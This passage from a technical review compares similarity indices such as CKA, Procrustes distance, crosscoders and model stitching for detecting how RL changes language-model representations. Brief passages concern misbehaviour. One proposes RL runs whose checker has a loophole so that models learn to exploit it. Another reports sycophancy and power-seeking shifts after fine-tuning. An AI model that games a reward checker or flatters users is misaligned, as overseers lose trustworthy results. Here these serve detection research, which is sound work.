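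Davari and colleagues say that they don't mean to discredit CKA, and that many applications may never involve the changes they studied. They advise using several indices and relating each result to the kind of similarity that the index measures. RL doesn't reward a model for keeping its CKA high, so there is little reason to suspect changes that look designed to manipulate the scores.

### What an average over tasks can guarantee

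*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) gives the best theoretical defence of CKA. It shows that CKA measures how closely predictions made from two models' hidden states agree.

Let z be a list of N target values, one for each input, such as 1 for a prompt that requests a missing tool and 0 for any other. Fit one linear readout of z to the starting checkpoint and another to the RL checkpoint, with a penalty on large weights. In Harvey and colleagues' version of the problem, the best predictions are proportional to Kz and Lz, so the inner product zᵀKLz measures how well they agree. Now average over random targets whose values are uncorrelated across inputs and have equal variance. With the usual normalisation, the result is exactly linear CKA:

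$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_z\langle Kz,Lz\rangle}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_z\lVert Kz\rVert^2\;\mathbb{E}_z\lVert Lz\rVert^2}}=\frac{\operatorname{tr}(KL)}{\lVert K\rVert_F\,\lVert L\rVert_F}=\text{CKA}(X,Y)$$

A CKA of 0.9993 therefore means that linear readouts of the two checkpoints agree almost perfectly on average, so RL can't have disrupted most of the information that is easy to read from the hidden states. The score also supports the broad version of the reuse claim, that RL leaves most of the existing representation available.

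The average agreement is much weaker evidence about any one behaviour because, like CKA, it emphasises high-variance directions. In the invented example, where two checkpoints share a topic feature but not a small one, the average is 0.9975 even though agreement on the small feature is zero.

One can calculate how large a feature RL could remove at a given score. Let s be the feature's share of the sum of squared variances. If RL deletes the feature and changes nothing else, then

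$$\text{CKA}=\sqrt{1-s}$$

At a score of 0.9993, s can be as large as 0.0014. In a model with 1,536 equally strong dimensions, that is enough for two of them to disappear. If one direction dominates with a variance of 100, a feature with a variance of up to 3.7 could disappear. If the model relied on that feature to decide whether to refuse a request or call a tool, losing it could change the model's behaviour but would barely lower the average.

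The random targets are also unlike real behaviours. For 200 prompts, each target is a list of 200 unrelated numbers, and almost none of these lists correspond to anything a model does. Agreement on these targets is evidence about a particular behaviour only if that behaviour resembles a typical target, and a behaviour that RL has specifically rewarded probably doesn't.

Harvey and colleagues' readouts are fitted separately to each model, which makes agreement easier. If RL rotates the whole space, the readouts still agree, but a probe trained before RL may fail. If RL adds a fixed vector to every representation, centring removes it from the comparison, but it could still push every input over an old probe's threshold. Even a probe that still works shows only that the information is present. A model could still represent that a request is harmful while its later layers stop using that information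 to refuse.

Procrustes distance gives a stronger guarantee than CKA, but still only about the average. Harvey and colleagues prove that if the Procrustes distance P between two suitably normalised matrices is small, the average distance between their readouts must be small too. The reverse need not hold. With d for the root-mean-square distance between the readouts' predictions and R for the participation ratio of the difference between the two normalised Gram matrices,

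$$P^2\le\sqrt{R}\;d$$

If the change is spread over 100 effective dimensions, P² can be up to ten times d. Many small changes can therefore add up to a substantial Procrustes distance while the average readout barely changes.

Measuring agreement on the worst task instead of the average one is of little use for comparing checkpoints. Harvey and colleagues show that the lowest possible agreement, over all targets of length 1, is the smallest eigenvalue of ½(KL + LK). This eigenvalue is never above zero, even for two identical models, because a target with the same value for every input always gives zero after centring.

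Choosing the target in advance is more promising, and Harvey and colleagues suggest it for testing specific hypotheses. For a target z that represents the behaviour in question, the agreement between the two readouts is

$$\text{agreement}(z)=\frac{z^{\top}KLz}{\lVert Kz\rVert\,\lVert Lz\rVert}$$

This score can still be misleadingly high if the behaviour correlates with a strong feature such as topic. Penalising the size of the predictions instead of the weights removes the extra emphasis on high-variance directions. The average of that version over random targets is the mean squared canonical correlation. For a single behaviour, researchers would also need to label every input, then fit the readouts on some inputs and compare them on others, which is work that a similarity index is meant to avoid.

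## Tests of whether the indices track behaviour

The reasons given so far for not overinterpreting a high score come mostly from formulas and invented examples. Several groups have also tested the indices on real networks whose behaviour they had measured separately. Most of these tests used fine-tuned classifiers or unrelated language models, so they provide only indirect evidence about RL checkpoints.

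### What a fair test needs

An index can fail by giving a high score to two models that behave differently, or a low score to two models whose differences don't affect behaviour. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) use two terms from statistics: an index has sensitivity if it responds to changes that affect behaviour, and specificity if it doesn't respond to changes that don't. A fair test has to check both, because sensitivity alone is easy to achieve. Dimension-wise correlation, for example, is sensitive, but it also responds when only the random starting weights change.

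*Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (2024) sets a similar standard, under which differences in behaviour should produce differences in measured similarity. Some other differences only reflect how a network originated or was built.

When RL has changed a model's answers, it has nearly always changed the representations that the indices compare. The only exception, as Klabunde and colleagues point out in their survey, is a difference that lies entirely in the final output layer. But representations can also change without changing the answers. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) shows mathematically that deep networks made only of linear layers can compute the same function while representing their inputs differently.

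Measured agreement in behaviour also depends on the choice of inputs. Two models may agree only because the inputs are easy, and Klabunde and colleagues note that unfamiliar inputs tend to reveal differences.

Ding and colleagues turn these requirements into a procedure:

1. Collect a set of representations that differ in some known respect, such as the layer or the random seed.
2. Measure some behaviour f for each one, such as the accuracy of a probe, and take the representation with the highest value as the reference, A.
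3. For every other representation B, calculate the behavioural difference |f(A) − f(B)| and the distance between A and B according to the index.
4. Rank the representations by each quantity and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

The reference should be an accurate model because two poor models can make quite different mistakes, and their representations would then be far apart even though their accuracies were the same. Even a good index won't reach a correlation of 1, since f covers only one behaviour and the representations may differ in ways that affect others. A good index does fairly well on many behaviours.

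### Deleting directions and changing seeds

Ding and colleagues began with two simpler tests on BERT, which has 12 layers with 768 dimensions each. To test specificity, they compared five pairs of BERT models that differed only in pre-training seed. Layer 7 of one model should be closer to layer 7 of the other than to distant layers of its own model. PWCCA failed because the two seventh layers were further apart by its measure than layer 7 was from any other layer in its own model. CKA passed, at least for layers three or more apart. Procrustes distance was in between, passing only for layers four or five apart.

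A test of sensitivity deleted principal directions from BERT's last layer, starting with the weakest, and measured the accuracy of a linear probe for the sentiment of film reviews. The probe's accuracy was 80% before any deletions, and chance was 50%. An index counted as detecting the damage once the distance it measured exceeded the usual distance between two models with different seeds.

| Index | Directions deleted before detection | Probe accuracy at that point |
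|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA did not register the damage until only about 23 of the 768 directions were left. By then, the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. This confirms on a real language model that CKA gives little weight to low-variance directions, as its formula implies.

The threshold makes all three indices look less sensitive than they might be in an RL comparison. Two separately pre-trained models are far apart, so a distance has to be large to exceed it. A starting checkpoint and its RL checkpoint share most of their weights, so a much smaller distance could be meaningful. The equivalent threshold for RL would be the distance between two RL runs that differ only in their seed. Without it, we can't tell whether a CKA of 0.9993 reflects the reward or ordinary variation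 between runs.

The full benchmark contained 30,480 examples and confirmed both weaknesses. CKA and the CCA family each did poorly on some tests, while Procrustes distance did consistently well. Models that differ only in their seeds can be equally accurate on ordinary inputs but differ widely in accuracy on inputs unlike the training data. The hardest tests were of whether an index calculated on ordinary inputs could predict that difference. Sometimes it could, which fits Brown and colleagues' result with fine-tuned BERT copies. But on one set of models, no index did significantly better than chance, which is a reason to doubt that a similarity score can predict what an RL checkpoint will do in untested situations.

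### Models trained to behave differently

Deleting directions in order of strength is artificial, since training doesn't usually change a network that way. Hayne, Jung and Carter (2024), in *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?*, applied the approach to convolutional image networks, whose representations have far more dimensions. They tested the indices by ablation (disabling part of a network) and concluded that interpretability methods will be more effective if they rely on indices that have passed such tests.

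*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger benchmark, using networks that differ because of how they were trained. It covers 24 indices, 14 network designs and seven datasets of graphs, language and images. Two of its six tests check whether an index falls as the accuracy or predictions of two models diverge. Three check whether it can separate groups of models trained differently, and the last checks whether it scores neighbouring layers as more similar than distant ones.

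One of the group tests comes close to planting a known behaviour. The researchers trained three groups of SmolLM2 models, each with 1.7 billion parameters, using five different seeds per group. Each training prompt included a hint that named an answer. The hint was always correct for one group, correct 84–89% of the time for another, and correct only as often as the most common answer would be for the third. Models trained with reliable hints learned to depend on them and lost accuracy when the hints in the test prompts were random.

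An index passes if it scores two models from the same group as more similar than two from different groups. Models in the same group still differ by seed, so the test checks specificity as well as sensitivity. The result is the area under a precision–recall curve, which is 1 when every same-group pair ranks above every mixed pair. With three groups of five models, 30 of the 105 pairs are same-group pairs, so a random ranking would score about 0.29.

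The table gives the SmolLM2 results. MNLI is a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, and SST2 consists of film reviews. The first two columns give rank correlations between the index and the difference in predicted probabilities for pairs of models that differ only by seed. The last two compare models trained on correct labels with models that had to memorise random ones. A random ranking would score about 0.44 in these columns.

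| Index | Prediction difference, MNLI | Prediction difference, SST2 | Hints, MNLI | Hints, SST2 | Random labels, MNLI | Random labels, SST2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Procrustes | 0.39 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SVCCA | 0.06 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| k-NN overlap | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Every index identified the models that had memorised random labels, and most identified the ones that relied on hints. The indices were much worse at predicting how much two ordinarily trained models would disagree. All the pairs in that test came from the same ten models, and pairs that share a model aren't independent, so small differences between the indices' correlations with disagreement mean little.

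Over all the language tests, linear CKA ranked first of the 24 indices, Procrustes seventh, SVCCA eighth, k-NN overlap twelfth and PWCCA seventeenth. Klabunde and colleagues therefore recommend CKA, or a related index called distance correlation, for language models. CKA ranked only eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. The language ranking seems to contradict Ding and colleagues, who favoured Procrustes, but the two benchmarks tested the indices on different changes. Ding and colleagues removed weak directions, to which CKA gives little weight. In the newer benchmark, training had changed the information the model's final classifier needed from the last layer, and such a change probably affects strong directions too.

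An index can also rank first and still be unreliable. In BERT, CKA's score for separating models by their reliance on hints was 0.59 on MNLI and 0.38 on SST2, the second not far above chance. The BERT models came from different pre-training runs, while the SmolLM2 models all came from one, as an RL checkpoint and its starting checkpoint do. Sharing a pre-training run may have made the effect of the hints easier to see in SmolLM2, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the ALBERT models also came from a single pre-trained model and CKA scored only 0.63 and 0.58 on them.

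Three of the detailed results bear on how researchers measure RL checkpoints:

- For BERT and ALBERT, averaging over all tokens instead of using the token that the classifier reads lowered CKA's score in six of eight comparisons with hints or random labels. The largest fall was from 0.84 to 0.43.
- Procrustes distance worked better in some tests when the researchers didn't first scale the two matrices to the same size. On BERT's random-label test with SST2, it scored 0.86 without scaling and 0.49 with it. The size of the hidden states evidently carried information about the training.
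- A very simple statistic did better than CKA on BERT's random-label tests. It is the average cosine between each hidden state and the mean hidden state, and the difference in this number between two models separated the groups with scores of 0.96 and 1.00, against 0.59 and 0.75 for CKA. It depends on the mean, which CKA removes by centring.

The benchmark is limited as evidence about RL because all its language models learned to classify sentences by supervised fine-tuning, and none went through RL. It also uses only the last layer, except in the test of neighbouring layers. The test prompts contained hints of the kind that triggered the planted behaviour, so a detector that works on them might fail on Wikipedia passages.

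*The Reasoning Trap* is the closest RL case, but it has no comparison group of models that received the same amount of RL without an increase in invented tools, so it can't show that CKA fell because of the change in behaviour.

The group design would transfer easily to RL. A researcher could train several copies of one checkpoint with GRPO, half with a correct checker and half with a checker that has a loophole. After confirming that the second half exploit the loophole, the researcher would test whether CKA or Procrustes can separate the two halves, first on text that invites the exploit and then on neutral text. With three runs per group, a perfect separation would happen by chance one time in ten, because six models divide into two groups of three in only ten ways. Five runs per group would reduce that probability to one in 126.

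### Evidence from language models at work

Three studies from 2026 relate similarity to what language models do on ordinary tasks, and they point in different directions.

*Convergence Without Understanding* sorted 800 problems by how many of 14 models solved them. Averaged over the 91 pairs of models, CKA was 0.897 on problems that at most four models solved and 0.830 on those that at least ten solved. Neighbour overlap was also higher on the problems that fewer models solved (0.645 against 0.584). CKA was higher when two models gave different answers (0.951) than when they gave the same one (0.906), the opposite of what one would expect if it tracked behaviour closely.

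The pattern was clear for science questions and questions about common misconceptions, almost absent for commonsense questions, and reversed for GSM8K, where CKA was 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. The researchers suggest that models that succeed at arithmetic have to work alike because there are few correct ways to do it, but they describe this as a post hoc explanation that still needs testing.

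Part of the pattern may also come from the measurement. The paper's formula is for ordinary CKA, which is biased upward when there are few inputs. Each group had only about 200 problems, and the bias could differ between hard and easy ones. The five problems that every model solved had a CKA of 0.912, but even unrelated models can score that high on five inputs. Models with random weights scored 0.864 with one another, while trained models scored 0.612. This could be due to bias or shared architecture, but in either case two models can evidently have a high CKA without having learned anything similar.

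The study also divided each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict whether the model would answer correctly. CKA averaged 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. These models have different vocabularies, so their last layers would have to differ even if they reasoned identically. An RL checkpoint has the same vocabulary as its starting checkpoint, so CKA between them need not drop as much in the later layers.

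*Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (Potter, Eisape and colleagues, 2026) found that similarity did predict behaviour. The researchers took 23 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters and had all 276 possible pairs, including each model with itself, play eight games. Four games rewarded cooperation. In one, a model gave a one-word hint and its partner had to guess the secret word. The other four were creative tasks, such as writing stories and haiku together. The researchers calculated CKA on text unrelated to the games.

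Pairs of models with higher CKA cooperated better but produced less novel writing. The most similar pairs made about 66% more correct guesses in the word game than the least similar pairs. Both associations remained after the researchers controlled for the models' sizes and the gap between their abilities, and both also appeared with debiased CKA. The associations were strongest in early layers, which Potter and colleagues take as a sign that similar representations of words and meanings matter most.

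So CKA on neutral text can correlate with behaviour in other settings. But the study is correlational, and models from the same family share training data, which could explain both their similarity and their cooperation. Potter and colleagues averaged CKA over all pairs of layers, and their scores on Wikipedia text ranged from 0.106 to 0.92, whereas scores for RL checkpoints differ only in the third or fourth decimal place. A relation across the wider range gives no reason to expect such small differences to predict anything.

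The third study includes RL checkpoints but doesn't use CKA. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained four instruction-tuned models on mathematics or programming, using either SFT or RLVR (with GRPO). They measured 15 kinds of behaviour unrelated to the task, including refusal of harmful requests, sycophancy (agreeing with users against the evidence) and willingness to accept correction. The average change was 4.96 percentage points after SFT and 1.53 after RLVR. Of the 60 combinations of model and metric, 18 shifted clearly after SFT and three after RLVR. All three RLVR shifts were in Llama-3.1-8B, which became better at resisting attempts to bypass its safety training and endorsed fewer stereotypes, but hallucinated more.

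For seven of these behaviours, the researchers collected contrasting texts, such as sycophantic and non-sycophantic replies, and averaged the hidden states for each kind. They chose the layer where the two kinds were easiest to separate and calculated how much training had changed the distance between the averages:

$$\text{ratio}=\frac{\lVert\mu_{\text{positive}}-\mu_{\text{negative}}\rVert_{\text{after training}}}{\lVert\mu_{\text{positive}}-\mu_{\text{negative}}\rVert_{\text{before training}}}$$

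A ratio below 1 means that the model separates the two kinds less than it used to. SFT lowered the ratio for several concepts, and RLVR mostly left it near 1. Changes in the ratio correlated with changes in behaviour for all seven concepts. The weakest correlation was 0.57, for willingness to coordinate with other AI systems, and the strongest was −0.95, for power-seeking. The correlation for refusal was 0.81.

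These correlations are strong, but they pool checkpoints from different training methods. SFT changed both the ratios and the behaviour a lot, while RLVR changed neither much. That alone would produce a correlation, even if the small differences among RLVR checkpoints were unrelated to behaviour. Each combination of model, method and task also had only one run, and several checkpoints may come from the same run. The sign of the correlation also varies by concept, so interpreting a fall in the power-seeking ratio would require behavioural tests.

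Elcock and colleagues got better evidence by varying a single setting in SFT, the strength of a penalty for moving away from the original model's next-token probabilities. As they raised it from 0 to 0.5, the average behavioural change fell from 4.68 to 2.29 points, and the ratios moved back towards 1. But the penalty pulls the whole model back, so this doesn't show that the concept distances cause the behaviour.

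In the same study, some behaviours, such as sycophancy, shifted early in SFT and then partly recovered, while the distance between the model's representations and the original ones kept growing. Anyone relying on an index of total change would have concluded that the behaviour was getting steadily worse.

### Crosscoders

A similarity index gives one number for a whole layer. A sparse crosscoder instead breaks two models' hidden states into a shared list of features and shows how strongly each model represents each one. The crosscoder extends the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild a hidden state from a few active features out of a long list.

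Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, used crosscoders to compare SFT and RL. For the same token, the crosscoder reads the hidden state a of the starting checkpoint (S) and the trained one (T), and combines them into one list of feature strengths f. It then rebuilds each hidden state with a separate set of directions, called a decoder:

$$f=\operatorname{ReLU}\big(W^{S}_{\text{enc}}a^{S}+W^{T}_{\text{enc}}a^{T}+b\big),\qquad \hat a^{S}=W^{S}_{\text{dec}}f+b^{S},\qquad \hat a^{T}=W^{T}_{\text{dec}}f+b^{T}$$

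Training minimises the squared error of both reconstructions, plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive:

$$\text{loss}=\sum_{i\in\{S,T\}}\lVert a^{i}-\hat a^{i}\rVert^2+\beta\sum_k f_k\sum_{i\in\{S,T\}}\lVert W^{i}_{\text{dec},k}\rVert$$

Each feature k then has one direction in each model. The longer the direction, the more the feature contributes to that model's hidden states. The normalised relative norm compares the two lengths:

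$$\text{NRN}_k=\frac{\lVert W^{T}_{\text{dec},k}\rVert_1}{\lVert W^{S}_{\text{dec},k}\rVert_1+\lVert W^{T}_{\text{dec},k}\rVert_1}$$

An NRN of 0.5 indicates a feature that both models share, and an NRN near 1 indicates one that only the trained model has. In the invented example where RL replaces one small feature with another and linear CKA barely falls, a crosscoder that captured both features would give the old one an NRN near 0 and the new one an NRN near 1. A researcher could then look at the texts that activate each feature.

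Shi and colleagues trained SFT and RL versions of Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on identical data, which removes a confound in most comparisons of the two methods. The RL versions kept more general ability. On a set of science questions, for instance, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 78.5%, its SFT version 51.8% and its RL version 89.5%.

With both SFT and RL, most features had an NRN near 0.5, and the number of features fell roughly exponentially towards both extremes. SFT quickly introduced many specialised features, which then stabilised. RL changed fewer features but continued to change them throughout training. Like the similarity indices, these results indicate that RL preserves most of the earlier representation, but they also show that a small part of it changes.

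The researchers then looked for features behind the RL model's wider gains. They selected features that, in every task, were more active in the RL model on problems it solved and the starting checkpoint did not. Disabling these features made the RL model substantially worse, and amplifying them in the starting checkpoint made it better, even on unfamiliar tasks. Such an intervention is much stronger evidence about behaviour than a similarity score, because it tests how changing the representation affects what the model does. The result also supports the reuse reading, since the starting checkpoint could already use the features once they were amplified.

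Crosscoders have weaknesses of their own, several of which follow from the formulas:

- The NRN compares only the lengths of the two directions. If RL rotated a feature's direction without changing its length, the feature would still count as shared.
- The penalty charges for each model's direction separately. If one model uses a feature only weakly, the crosscoder may save on the penalty by shrinking that direction to zero, and the feature then looks specific to the other model.
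- The reconstruction error is in squared units, so strong features matter most, as they do in CKA. A crosscoder with a limited number of features may leave out a weak one that affects behaviour.
- To compare a feature's activity in the two models, Shi and colleagues fed the encoder one model's hidden state at a time, although it had learned from both together. Its readings may be less accurate in that setting.

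Two crosscoders trained separately learn different lists of features, so feature 2,026 in one does not correspond to feature 2,026 in the other. Shi and colleagues therefore trained another crosscoder on all three models at once to tell whether a feature was new in the SFT version, the RL version or both.

### Model stitching

Stitching tests directly whether one model can use another's hidden states. The researcher runs an input through the first layers of a front model, f, passes the result through a small connecting layer, T, and feeds it into the remaining layers of an end model, g:

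$$h(x)=g_{>j}\big(T(f_{\le i}(x))\big),\qquad T(a)=Wa+b$$

In model stitching, both models stay frozen and only the layer connecting them is trained. If the combined model works about as well as the model that supplies the later layers does alone, the two sets of hidden states are compatible for that task. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2026) describes earlier studies that used stitching to argue that independently trained image networks develop compatible internal representations.

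The meaning of a success depends on whether the connecting layer is trained to produce correct answers, to reproduce the end model's own predictions, or to match the end model's hidden states. Athanasiadis and colleagues consider the first two targets too lenient, because the layer can meet them by any route that leads to the right output. The third can be too strict, because it penalises differences that would not have affected the later layers' output.

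The more lenient versions of stitching can be badly misleading. *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* reports successful stitches between models with very different biases, and even between models trained for unrelated tasks on different kinds of data. It also reports stitching clustered random noise into image classifiers. If the front model keeps the classes in separate clusters, the connecting layer only has to map each cluster to the region that the end model associates with that class. A successful stitch therefore doesn't show that the two models use the same evidence to recognise the classes.

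Athanasiadis and colleagues propose a version of stitching that addresses this problem. Starting from random noise, they build an artificial image that produces nearly the same hidden state in the front model as a real image does. If the end model uses the same features, it should respond similarly to both images. They train the connecting layer on the artificial images and test it on real ones, so the stitched model performs poorly when the end model depends on features that the front model does not use. This method revealed differences between models trained on different visual cues, which ordinary stitching had missed. It also showed that networks made robust to adversarial images are less similar to ordinary networks than earlier work had suggested.

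All of these experiments used small image classifiers. The remedy would be harder to apply to text, because a word can't be adjusted gradually as a pixel can. The connecting layer is a bigger problem, because for a language model with 1,536 dimensions, W has about 2.4 million adjustable weights, which could undo much of the change a researcher wants to detect.

RL comparisons can omit the connecting layer, because both checkpoints started with the same axes. A researcher can pass hidden states from one checkpoint unchanged into the later layers of the other, as Ciaperoni and colleagues did with their medical models. If the combined model fails but works once a rotation fitted on other text is added, RL has probably moved the axes and kept most of the information that the task needs. If it still fails with the rotation, the later layers depend on something that the other checkpoint's hidden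 states don't supply in a usable form.
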